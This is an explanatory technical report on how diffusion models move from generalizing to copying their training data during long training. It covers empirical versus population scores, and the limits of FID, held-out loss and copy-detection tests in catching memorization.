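# Why Generative Models Generalize Early in Training and Copy Their Data Later

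## What generalizing and copying mean for a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that takes in a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, and produces more examples of the same kind. Diffusion models, a leading type for images, do this by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The early-learning phenomenon is a pattern in how these models change during long training on a limited collection. At first the output is poor. Later the faces look right, and none of them is in the training set. If training continues far enough, the model begins to reproduce the training photographs almost pixel for pixel.

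Copying matters for privacy and copyright, since the training photographs may be private or belong to somebody. The shift from generalizing to copying is also odd, because the same algorithm lowers the same error throughout training, and that error is lowest when the model copies its data.

### Training and sampling

Take a clean image y, written as a list of pixel values, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. The result is x = y + σε, where ε stands for standard Gaussian noise. A small σ makes the picture grainy, and a very large one leaves nothing visible. The network receives x and σ and outputs a guess at y. In the notation of Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, this function is the denoiser D(x; σ), and training lowers the average squared error of its guesses:

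L(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ E ‖D(yᵢ + σε; σ) − yᵢ‖²

Here y₁, …, yₙ are the n training examples and E is an average over the random noise. In practice, training also averages over many noise levels, giving some more weight than others. L is the denoising loss, called the training loss when computed on the training examples and the held-out loss when computed on examples the developer kept out of training. Many papers call the held-out loss the test or validation loss.

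To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise at a high level (σ = 80 in the design of Karras and colleagues, for pixel values with a spread of about 0.5). It uses the denoiser to estimate the clean image, moves x part of the way towards that estimate, lowers σ to match, and repeats until no noise is left. Karras and colleagues' sampler needs 35 calls to the network per image. One step is not enough because the best estimate at high noise is a blur close to the average of the whole dataset, and detail appears only as σ falls.

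Much of the literature speaks of the score instead of the denoiser. The score at noise level σ is the gradient of the logarithm of the density of noisy data, ∇ log p(x; σ), a field of arrows pointing towards where noisy data are denser. For the denoiser that minimizes the loss, the two are tied by a simple formula:

score(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

So whoever has one has the other.

### What perfect training would produce

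At each noisy input x, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the mean of all the clean examples that could have produced x, each weighted by its probability given x. If the loss were averaged over the true distribution of images, this mean would be the population denoiser, and the corresponding score would be the population score. Ideally, a network would learn this score, because sampling with it would produce new images from the true distribution.

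But the loss runs over n examples. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, worked out what that does. Fix a noisy input x. Training example yᵢ yields x with a density proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²), so the part of the loss that depends on the output at x is a sum of squared distances ‖D − yᵢ‖² with these weights. Setting its derivative to zero gives

D̂(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, with wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖²/2σ²)

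The best possible denoiser, as far as the training loss is concerned, returns a weighted average of training images. Put it into the formula for the score and the result is Σᵢ wᵢ(x)(yᵢ − x)/σ². That is exactly the gradient of the logarithm of

p̂(x; σ) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; yᵢ, σ²I),

a mixture of n Gaussian bumps of width σ, one centred on each training example. This is the empirical score.

Sampling with the empirical score returns training examples. As σ shrinks, the bumps narrow and the weights wᵢ concentrate on the nearest example. The output of the last sampling step is a weighted average of training examples, and Gu and colleagues proved that the nearest example's weight goes to one as the remaining noise goes to zero. Their result holds both for deterministic samplers and for samplers that add fresh noise along the way. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note an exception in *Why Diffusion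 Models Don't Memorize* for training sets that grow exponentially with the number of dimensions of the data. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels already has 1,024 dimensions, so no real training set is close to large enough.

Gu and colleagues also rewrote the training loss as the average squared distance between the network's score and the empirical score, plus a constant that training cannot change. Every reduction in the training loss therefore brings the network closer, on average over noisy training inputs, to the empirical score, the function that copies the training data. A case small enough to compute by hand partly explains how the network can still produce new images for so long as it gets closer to that function.

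### Two points on a line

Suppose the data are single numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the training set is two points, −1 and +1. The weighted average above then simplifies to D̂(x; σ) = tanh(x/σ²). The population denoiser is x/(1 + σ²), which shrinks the noisy number towards zero. The table compares the two denoisers.

| | Empirical denoiser, tanh(x/σ²) | Population denoiser, x/(1 + σ²) |
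|---|---|---|
| Guess at x = 0.3 when σ = 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.275 |
| Guess at x = 0.3 when σ = 3 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Loss on the two training points, σ = 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.083 |
| Loss on new draws from the true distribution, σ = 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.083 |
| End point of a sample that starts at x = 5 with σ = 10 | 1 | 0.50 |

At low noise, the empirical and population denoisers disagree sharply. Given the input 0.3, the empirical denoiser returns almost exactly the training point +1, while the population denoiser returns a value close to 0.3. The scores have opposite signs, about +7.7 for the empirical score and −0.28 for the population score. At σ = 3, the two denoisers' outputs differ by only three thousandths, because heavy noise blurs the two training points into a single lump that looks much like a blurred normal distribution. A network can therefore approach both targets at once as it lowers its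 training loss at high noise, but not at low noise.

The loss rows show why developers hold out examples. The empirical denoiser has a much lower training loss than the population denoiser, 0.001 against 0.083, but its error on new draws is about five times as large. A developer who tracked only the training loss would see steady improvement even as the model came to copy its data.

The two functions also differ in shape. At σ = 0.3, the empirical denoiser rises from near −1 to near +1 within a few tenths around zero. Its slope at the centre is 11, compared with 0.92 for the population denoiser. Bonnaire and colleagues show the same contrast in a one-dimensional example, where the learned score first settles close to the smooth population score, stays there for a long stretch of training, and only much later takes on the jagged shape of the empirical score.

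### Novelty, fidelity and the three stages of a long run

For a classifier, generalization means accuracy on unseen cases. For a generative model, it requires two properties, which Marion and Wu (2026) call novelty and fidelity in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. Novelty is the absence of copies of training data among the samples, and fidelity is the closeness of the samples to the true distribution. A model that emits pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity. Marion and Wu credit a model that copies with high fidelity, since each of its samples is a genuine example, but it has no novelty.

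How faithful a copier seems depends on how one measures fidelity. The copier on the line produces only −1 and +1, so its samples look nothing like a bell curve. But they have mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the standard normal, so a measure that compares only means and variances would not distinguish the two. FID, a common image score, makes this kind of comparison on a network's features.

With these terms the phenomenon can be stated more exactly. Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on small grey images of celebrities' faces, saved the model at many points along the run, and checked both the quality of the samples and the share that were copies. They distinguish three stages:

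- From the start until a time τ_gen, the samples are poor. They are new only in the sense in which noise is new.
- Between τ_gen and a later time τ_mem, the samples are good and none of them is a copy. This stretch is the generalization window.
- After τ_mem, copies appear, and their share grows as training goes on.

Time, τ, is the number of optimization steps. Early stopping ends the run before the training loss reaches its minimum, usually where the held-out loss is lowest, in the hope of stopping inside the window. Not every run has a third stage. If n is large enough for a given number of parameters p, the network cannot represent the empirical score, and according to Bonnaire and colleagues, the model then never copies its data, however long it trains.

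The same order appears in data very different from faces. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports experiments on artificial sequences built from known rules, which let a program check whether a sample is valid. The models first produced valid sequences absent from the training set and later reproduced training sequences.

Not all papers measure τ_mem the same way, so their values need to be compared with care. Bonnaire and colleagues use the time when the share of copies starts to rise, while Marion and Wu use the time when the held-out loss diverges from the training loss. The two times are close, but Bonnaire and colleagues found that the losses separate first and copies follow after a consistent lag, because a network must fit the empirical score rather well before its samples land on training images. The start of copying is not sharp either, since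 in the experiments on artificial sequences, fragments of training examples became more frequent in the output before the first whole copy appeared. As Marion and Wu stress, stopping before τ_mem guarantees only that the samples are novel, not that they are good.

### Where the name comes from

The phrase "early learning" comes from work on classifiers (networks that assign labels to images) trained on data in which some labels are wrong. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and replaced the labels or inputs of between 20% and 80% of the training examples with random ones. With random labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before accuracy on the training set was high, and then declined. The networks first learned patterns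 that many images share and only afterwards fitted the arbitrary labels one by one.

A second experiment in the same work supports that interpretation. Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times from different random starts, each time for a single pass over the data. On real data, the network nearly always classified many of the examples correctly and nearly always got others wrong, as one would expect if simple shared patterns explain some images but not others. When they replaced the images with noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty.

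In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) randomly flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the data. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but by the end it repeated the false labels. They called this the early-learning phenomenon and credited Arpit and colleagues with describing it.

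They also proved that this behaviour doesn't require a deep network, by showing that it occurs in a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds, when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. Early in training, all examples contribute to the gradient with similar strength, and since most labels are right, the sum points towards the correct boundary. As the classifier comes to fit the correctly labelled examples, their contributions shrink, while those of the mislabelled examples grow until they dominate. With so many dimensions, the classifier can fit all the false labels, and it eventually memorizes them.

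Later papers applied the phrase to models that output images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, studied a technique that restores a damaged picture by fitting an untrained network to that picture alone. The network reproduces the content first and the noise later, which they describe as "early learning then overfitting". For diffusion models, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, use "early learning (or early generalization)" for the pattern this report examines. They trained student models on images generated by a teacher model, so they knew the true distribution (the teacher's) and could measure each student's distance from it. With 64 or 4,096 training images, the distance fell to a minimum early in training and then rose. With 4,096 images, the student generalized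 at epoch 85 (an epoch is one pass through the data) but no longer did at epoch 500. With 65,536 images, the distance fell, rose for a while and then fell again towards the end.

The borrowed name fits only in part. Memorizing a mislabelled dataset is harmful because some of its labels are false, whereas every photograph in a diffusion model's training set is real. The counterpart of the wrong labels is the accident of which n examples were sampled. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) makes this explicit by splitting the empirical score into the population score, which is the same for every training set, and a remainder that depends on the particular examples drawn. In both settings, the model learns the shared part first and the accidental part later.

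### Why a classifier can fit everything and still generalize

The analogy with classifiers fails at the end of training. A classifier can fit every training example and remain accurate on new ones. Arpit and colleagues start from the observation that networks with the capacity to fit pure noise still do well on real data. Theorists call a perfect fit that does no harm benign overfitting. Experiments with flipped labels show that it has limits, but when most labels are correct, reaching the minimum of the training loss need not make a classifier less accurate on new examples.

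A diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly must copy it, because of the noise added during training. A classifier's training loss depends only on its outputs at the n training inputs, so infinitely many functions fit equally well, and training often settles on one that also works on other inputs. If the training points −1 and +1 had different labels, for example, a boundary anywhere between them would fit both perfectly. In a diffusion model, Gaussian noise spreads each training point over the whole line, so the denoising loss depends on the model's output at every x. With the same two points, the only output that minimizes the loss at x = 0.3 and σ = 0.3 is 0.997, which is close to the training point +1. Marion and Wu conclude more generally that the loss cannot reach zero, that its global minimizer is the score of the Gaussian mixture centred on the training points, and that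 a model cannot both fit perfectly and produce novel samples.

The pressure to copy can be weak, though. At σ = 0.3, only about one noisy input in a hundred falls between 0.2 and 0.4, so a wrong guess there adds little to the average loss. A network can therefore stay near the population denoiser for a long time while its training loss is already low.

Gu and colleagues note that Inception v3, a classifier with under 25 million parameters, can almost memorize the labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, while the diffusion model of Karras and colleagues, with about 56 million parameters, produced no copies during standard training on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. This comparison is weak evidence about capacity, because a label is a single word and an image is thousands of numbers. But it does show that a widely used diffusion model, trained in the ordinary way, ends up far from the minimum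 of its training loss. Gu and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to represent the empirical score, or that it may be able to but the optimization fails to reach it. Favero and colleagues emphasize training time, since even a network with ample capacity generalizes first and copies only if training lasts long enough.

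## What FID, held-out loss and copy counts can detect

To locate τ_gen and τ_mem in a real run, an experimenter must measure sample quality and the share of copies at many checkpoints. Most papers measure quality with FID. FID responds weakly to copying and sometimes improves as copying increases, so what a published FID curve means depends a good deal on how the experimenter computed it.

### What FID computes

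Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images by trying to fool a second network. To compute FID, one feeds the generated images and a reference set of real images through the classifier Inception v3 and records 2,048 numbers, or features, from a late layer for each image. Let μ_g and Σ_g be the mean and covariance of the features of the generated images, and μ_r and Σ_r those of the reference images. Then

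FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

If both sets of features were Gaussian, this would be the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them, which is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. No term in the formula compares a generated image with any single training image.

The experimenter has to choose a reference set and the number of images to generate. Heusel and colleagues used the training images as the reference and generated 50,000 images. The number matters because means and covariances from a finite sample contain random errors, and squaring these errors pushes FID upwards. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the bias from using N generated images is about K/N, where K depends on the generator. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs of identical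 design and found that which one scored better depended on N. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) found that the bias was still strong at 10,000 images when comparing the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which are all real photographs. It also proposed the kernel Inception distance, which has an unbiased estimator.

### What copying costs in a toy case

Sampling error of this kind also determines how much FID a perfect copier loses. Suppose that the d features are independent standard normal variables, so that the true mean is 0 and the true covariance is the identity matrix I. The copier draws at random from its n training examples, without limit. The mean of its output is therefore the training mean m, and the covariance is the training covariance S. Measured against the true distribution,

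FID = ‖m‖² + Tr(I + S − 2S^½) = ‖m‖² + ‖S^½ − I‖²,

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Each of the d entries of m has variance 1/n, so ‖m‖² is d/n on average. For the covariance, write S = I + E. When n is much larger than d, the error E is small and S^½ is close to I + E/2, so the covariance part of FID is about a quarter of the sum of the squared entries of E. The d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal each have variance of about 1/n and the d entries on it about 2/n, which adds up to d(d + 1)/n. The total is

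cost of copying ≈ d/n + d(d + 1)/(4n)

With d = 100, this comes to 2.6 for a training set of 1,000 examples and 0.05 for one of 50,000. By comparison, a generator whose samples are all new but whose feature means are each off by a tenth of a standard deviation has an FID of 100 × 0.1² = 1. The table gives the scores of three generators with unlimited samples.

| Generator | n = 1,000, against the true distribution | n = 1,000, against the training set | n = 50,000, against the true distribution | n = 50,000, against the training set |
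|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copier | 2.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Perfect generator, all samples new | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Slightly flawed generator, all samples new | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

The copier's FID against the true distribution is worse than the slightly flawed generator's when n is 1,000 and about nineteen times better when n is 50,000. The two scores are equal at roughly 2,600 examples. The copier's FID against the training set is zero at every n, which is better than even the perfect generator's. FID should therefore rise visibly when copying begins only if training data are scarce and the reference set includes many images from outside the training set. Real Inception features are correlated and have unequal variances, which changes the constants but not the 1/n scaling. The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a run on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images in which FID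 against the whole dataset rose only gradually after copying began.

The calculation assumes that the copier reproduces all its examples equally often. If it reproduces example i with probability wᵢ, then Σwᵢ² replaces 1/n. A copier with 50,000 examples that takes half of its samples from just 100 of them has an FID of about 6 instead of 0.05. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with many duplicates of certain images. Of 50,000 samples, 16,605 were copies, and FID was 26.46, against 3.90 for a control model. Removing the copies lowered it to 4.70. FID rose because a few images were overrepresented, and most of the increase would not have occurred if the model had copied its whole training set evenly.

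### Comparing distances to training and held-out images

One might hope to expose a copier by computing FID twice, once against the training images and once against held-out images, and watching for a gap. Marion and Wu give a reason why this fails. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so for any set of generated images G

|√FID(G, training) − √FID(G, held-out)| ≤ √FID(training, held-out)

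The training and held-out images come from the same distribution, so the right-hand side is small and the two distances on the left must stay close whatever the model generates. In Marion and Wu's runs on CIFAR-10, the two distances differed little or not at all throughout training, even as the model went from generating new images to generating copies. The same was true of the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points along many single directions and averages the results.

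The inequality allows a gap when a model copies almost perfectly. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) scored the training set as though a model had generated it. The set's FID was 0.51 against training data and 5.63 against test data, while a GAN of the time scored 38.6 against both. Such a gap is easy to see only if the model copies so completely that hardly any other error remains. Marion and Wu's networks had presumably not reached that point.

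Even against test images, memorizing the training set beat the GAN by a factor of nearly seven. Gulrajani and colleagues trace the problem to the number of samples that a measure needs. If m samples are enough to estimate a measure accurately, that measure cannot distinguish a good generator from a fixed list of m² of the generator's outputs, because m draws from the list will probably include no repeats. They therefore proposed training a new network to tell generated images from held-out ones and using its success as the score. Such a network can process millions of samples, enough to learn which images recur. On this measure, where lower is better, the GAN scored 12.9 against test data and the memorized training set scored 14.7.

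### What happened when people competed on FID

Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, report on a public competition in which 924 teams trained generators on 20,579 photographs of dogs. Expecting contestants to exploit FID by copying, the organizers multiplied it by a penalty. For each generated image, they found the most similar training image in a network's feature space and took the cosine distance between the two (zero for identical directions). With s as the average of these distances,

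MiFID = FID / s if s is below a cut-off, and FID otherwise.

MiFID stands for memorization-informed FID. Bai and colleagues then read the code behind the 1,000 top submissions. The submissions that copied on purpose had some of the best FIDs in the competition, and one popular design was a GAN that its author had deliberately trained to memorize. The penalty caught most of the cheating, but some contestants avoided it by passing the training photographs through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The slight loss of detail kept s above the cut-off. Because s is an average, it would also barely change if a model copied in only a few per cent of its samples.

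Among 500 legitimate submissions, the correlation between FID and s was above 0.95. Bai and colleagues read this as a sign of widespread unintentional memorization, but the data don't establish that. Any model that improves will produce images closer to real photographs, including those in the training set. Without a comparison to held-out photographs, s cannot distinguish this improvement from memorization.

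*A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) later found the same weakness in FID on medical images. It mixed increasing numbers of duplicates into sets of MRI scans, and FID fell, which would normally indicate better images.

### FID and visible quality

FID is also an imperfect measure of fidelity, so changes in it during training may have nothing to do with copying. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 people to tell real images from the output of 41 generators. On three of the four datasets, participants most often mistook diffusion models' images for real ones, yet GANs frequently had better FIDs. Stein and colleagues attribute this mismatch to Inception v3, which relies on the features that matter for its ImageNet classes. In photographs of faces, these features often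 lie outside the face. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, made the scores agree with human judgement. This change doesn't solve the problem of detecting copying, because the formula still compares only means and covariances.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. When they compared images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a standard set of photographs, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance. This direction ran from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple subject. Taking more sampling steps improved individual images, as scored by a model of human preferences, but made FID worse, and two thirds of the increase lay along this direction. A rise in FID late in training could likewise come from a drift in subject matter rather than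 from copying.

### Counting copies

A more direct approach is to search the training set for the nearest match to each sample. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses a simple rule. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances in pixel values from a generated image to its nearest and second-nearest training images. The image counts as a copy if

d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

Dividing by d₂ adjusts for kinds of picture that are close to many others, such as photographs of plain sky. For these, a small d₁ alone is weak evidence of copying.

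The rule detects a partial copy only if it is nearly complete. Suppose a sample reproduces a fraction f of a training image exactly and fills the rest with unrelated content. If unrelated images typically lie a distance D apart, then d₁ is about D√(1 − f) and d₂ is about D, so the ratio drops below 1/3 only if f is greater than 8/9. A sample that copies a whole face from one photograph onto a new background may well pass as original. The rule may also miss a copy shifted sideways by a few pixels, because its edges no longer line up with those of the source, or a copy in different colours, because every pixel has changed. It can also miss copies of images that have near-duplicates in the training set. If two training images are nearly identical, a close copy of one is almost as close to the other, so the ratio is near 1 unless the copy is exact to the pixel.

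Stein and colleagues used a variant that considers more neighbours (50 for CIFAR-10, which contains many duplicates). They found exact copies in the output of most of their CIFAR-10 models but no conclusive case on three larger datasets. On those datasets, they found samples that matched a training image in content but not pixel by pixel, and they could not always tell whether these were copies or typical pictures of their kind. They did not design their search to detect collages of several training images.

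Comparing features instead of pixels makes a test more tolerant of small edits. Marion and Wu used SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, which turns each image into a list of numbers. They counted a sample as a copy if its list had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with that of any training image. Because each list describes a whole image, a new image with one copied detail can still score below 0.6.

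The threshold for counting a sample as a copy is a matter of judgement. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) set it at 0.85 after inspecting its data, which were microscope images of embryos, presumably because embryos look much alike. The paper checked 50 samples for each model and setting. If one in a hundred of a model's samples is a copy, a set of 50 will contain no copies about 60% of the time.

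### Telling copies from chance resemblance

Some samples will resemble training examples by accident, and a copy rate means little without an estimate of how many. With the two training points −1 and +1 from the earlier example, the ratio rule counts any number between 0.5 and 2, or between −2 and −0.5, as a copy. A perfect generator, which draws from the standard normal distribution without seeing the training points, would have a copy rate of 57%. Such accidents are far rarer among images, which have thousands of dimensions, but the rule doesn't measure how rare.

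Several measures are meant to correct for this, and Stein and colleagues tested three of them on CIFAR-10 models whose copies they had already counted. None was reliable. Two of the three gave much the same values when the researchers replaced the training set with test images, which the models could not have memorized. One of these two was the data-copying test, whose score becomes strongly negative when generated samples lie closer to the training set than held-out examples do. In a two-dimensional toy problem, its score was −25 for a model that had memorized its data and −16 for one that had only shrunk the distribution towards its centres.

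Majhi and Bagchi (2026) explain in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that samples crowded into the densest part of a distribution are close to every real example, whether or not the model trained on it. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution, then sampled from a narrower one without using either set. The data-copying test still gave a score of −9.8, which indicates copying and is far beyond what chance would allow.

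They correct for this by shuffling the training and held-out labels. They first measure how much more the samples resemble the training images than the held-out images, then repeatedly reassign the real images to the two groups at random and recompute the difference. If the original difference is no larger than the shuffled ones, the test gives no evidence that the model depends on the particular images it trained on. For the narrow distribution, this swap test gave a p-value of 0.91, correctly showing no evidence of copying.

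Majhi and Bagchi then applied several statistics to 29 generators, of which 4 copied heavily, 24 copied little or nothing, and one was marginal. Every statistic identified the 4. Among the 24, the data-copying test in its usual form raised 10 false alarms. The share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image was significant for 7, even under the swap test, which shuffles the training and held-out labels. Those 7 had adapted to their training images without reproducing them, which matters for early stopping. Only a count of very close matches, within a quarter of the typical spacing between real images, raised no alarms among the 24. The count uses pixel distances, so it can miss shifted and recoloured copies. The swap test also needs a random sample of held-out images from the same source, and none are left if the model was trained on all the available data.

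### What the held-out loss measures

The held-out loss requires no samples from the model and no threshold. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, set out what it measures. Written for the denoiser at noise level σ,

held-out loss = C + E ‖D(x; σ) − D*(x; σ)‖²

where D* is the population denoiser and C is the error that remains even for D*, because noise destroys information. C does not depend on the model. Apart from sampling error, then, any increase in the held-out loss means that the network has moved away from the population denoiser. In the example of the two points at σ = 0.3, C accounts for 0.083 of the empirical denoiser's loss of 0.41 on new draws, and its distance from D* for the other 0.33. Since the training loss measures the distance from the empirical denoiser in the same way, a training loss that keeps falling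 while the held-out loss rises means that the network is moving towards copying. FID gives no comparable indication.

However, the held-out loss is a poor guide to how the samples look. Marion and Wu say this is why practitioners select models by FID. They point to guidance, which strengthens the influence of a label or prompt on the sample. Guidance makes images look better but lowers the likelihood of real data under the model, a quantity closely related to the denoising loss. Part of the mismatch arises because the loss is computed on real images with noise added, whereas during sampling the network works on its own earlier output, where small errors can accumulate. The loss also averages over noise levels, and C is large at high noise, so a difference that is obvious in the finished picture may hardly change the total.

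Averaging the loss over held-out images can also hide copying. A model that has memorized a few heavily duplicated photographs and learned the rest of the distribution well should have an almost normal held-out loss, because few held-out images resemble the ones it memorized. Only a search through its samples would reveal those copies. When data are scarce, holding images back also leaves even fewer for training. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, avoid this problem by looking for signs of memorization in the network's internal features, which they can compute from the training images alone.

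## Image models trained until they copy

The most informative experiments on early learning record the losses, copy rate and FID at the same checkpoints of a long run. Favero and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, training a network of about 0.5 billion parameters on subsets of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 images. They trained for 262,144 steps on each subset and repeated every run three times.

The network had ample room to store its training data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so even the largest subset holds about 50 million numbers, a tenth of the parameter count. At 128 images per step, training used each image about 2,000 times in the largest subset and about 16,000 times in the smallest. Urfin and colleagues also give a figure of about 2,000 for a standard training recipe on the whole of CIFAR-10, so that many passes is not extreme.

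### From no copies to nothing but copies

At regular checkpoints, Favero and colleagues computed the loss on the training images and on 1,024 held-out images. They also generated 32,768 samples and counted copies with the ratio rule, d₁ / d₂ < 1/3.

For all four subsets, training loss and held-out loss fell together at first, then split, and copies began to appear around the time of the split. Favero and colleagues take this split as τ_mem. It came later in larger subsets, roughly in proportion to n. The share of copies grew until the end of the run, when it was 1% for the model trained on 16,384 images and reached 100% for smaller subsets.

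Favero and colleagues report FID only for the model trained on 16,384 images, measured against all 60,000 training and test images of CIFAR-10. FID fell to a minimum of 5.4 close to τ_mem, when the copy rate was 0%, and then rose. If none of the 32,768 samples met the copying rule, the true rate at that point was very probably below one in 10,000. But the count leaves out partial copies, and whole copies tend to appear some time after the losses split.

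Exact copies can explain very little of the later rise in FID. Suppose that a fraction c of a generator's samples are copies, spread evenly over the training set, and that the rest come from the true distribution. The errors in the mean and covariance are then c times those of a generator that only copies. FID depends on the squares of these errors, so copying raises it by c² times as much. With c = 0.01, the increase is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if every sample were a copy. Favero and colleagues attribute the rise to a loss of diversity relative to the reference images. If so, most of that loss must come from samples that the copying rule does not count, such as partial copies, blends of several training images, or new images that are too close to the training set.

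In a second experiment, Favero and colleagues used a much larger image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which makes pictures from captions and had already trained on a vast collection of captioned web images. They continued its training on 8,192 captioned pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. The run again lasted 262,144 steps, but with only 16 images per step, so it used each picture 512 times. The two losses fell together and then diverged, as on CIFAR-10.

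To check for copying, they generated 200 images at step 8,192 and 200 more at the end, and compared each with its nearest training picture using SSCD, the copy-detection network. At step 8,192, after 16 passes through the data, the samples resembled their nearest training pictures about as much as the pictures in the collection resembled one another. By the end, the similarity score had doubled, and some samples were recognizable replicas. This run provides little evidence about how a model first comes to generalize, since Stable Diffusion could already make good pictures before the experiment began. It does show that such a model still moves towards copying when trained long enough on a small set.

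### Two models that share no training images

A low copy rate shows that a model's images are new, but not that they are realistic. To test whether a model has learned something about faces in general, Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. At each checkpoint, they generated an image from each model, using the same starting noise and the same random numbers in every later sampling step, and compared the two images.

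Favero and colleagues took the idea of comparing models trained on separate sets from Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat (2024), who compared them only after training had finished. Networks too small to memorize their data learned the same score from either set, while overparameterized networks, which have enough parameters to fit the training set exactly, memorized their data. Favero and colleagues followed overparameterized models throughout training, which makes it possible to see whether such models agree before they copy.

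Agreement between the two models is evidence of generalization because, once the experimenter fixes all the random numbers, the score alone determines which image the sampler produces from given starting noise. Two models that have both learned the population score must therefore produce the same image from the same noise. If each has instead learned the empirical score of its own training set, each will return a photograph from that set.

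The earlier example of data on a line, where the model was trained on −1 and +1, shows this contrast. Suppose a second model is trained on −1.4 and 0.2, and both samplers start at x = 5 with σ = 10. Both end at 0.50 when they use the population denoiser, but with its own empirical denoiser each ends at one of its training points, the first at 1 and the second at 0.2.

Favero and colleagues whitened the images, which removes the pixel correlations common to the whole collection, and then measured agreement by cosine similarity. Without whitening, two unrelated portraits could score as similar because both are smooth and have a face in the middle. The two models produced nearly identical faces up to τ_mem. Their similarity then fell steadily, while each model's samples grew more like the photographs in its own training set.

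This is stronger evidence than a copy count, because neither model could have obtained the shared faces by storing its data. But the test detects only errors that differ between the two models. Two networks that returned the average face for every input would produce identical outputs despite having learned almost nothing. The CelebA models shared a milder flaw. Favero and colleagues describe the faces generated before τ_mem as having parts that were coherent locally but did not fit together. With 2,048 photographs, the two models had learned the same approximation to the population score, but it was still visibly wrong when copying began.

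### Measuring the distance to a known distribution

Detecting a shared error requires knowing the image that the population score would produce from a given starting noise. Nobody knows this image for real photographs, but in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues the teacher model provides it. They trained the teacher, a diffusion model with 55.7 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and then trained students on its output.

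They call this distillation, which usually means compressing a large model into a smaller or faster one. In their experiments on training time, however, the student was the same size as the teacher and was trained only on the teacher's images, with the usual denoising loss. The student was therefore like any diffusion model trained on n examples, except that the experimenters could run the teacher to see what each starting noise should produce.

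The set-up also makes the student's task easier in one respect, because the teacher is a network of the same design, so the student can represent the target exactly. That might not be possible with real photographs, so the results may overstate the student's ability to generalize.

To compare student and teacher, Zhang and colleagues introduced the probability flow distance, or PFD. Let Φ_p(z) be the image that a deterministic sampler produces from starting noise z when it follows the exact score of a distribution p. Then

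PFD(p, q) = (E_z ‖Ψ(Φ_p(z)) − Ψ(Φ_q(z))‖²)^½

where Ψ converts an image into a list of features and E_z is an average over starting noises. In practice, one gives both models the same 10,000 noises, measures how far apart the two images are in each case, and takes the root mean square. The main experiments use SSCD for the features.

On the line, PFD detects the copier that a comparison of means and variances cannot. Write the starting noise as z standard deviations. The population score sends z to z, while the empirical score of the points −1 and +1 sends it to +1 if z is positive and to −1 if z is negative. The average squared difference is

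E(z − sign z)² = 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.40

which gives a PFD of 0.64.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, when Ψ leaves the image unchanged, PFD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and is never smaller than the 2-Wasserstein distance. The second result holds because pairing images by their starting noise is one way to move the first distribution onto the second, though not always the shortest. These guarantees weaken when Ψ is a feature network, because two different images can have the same features.

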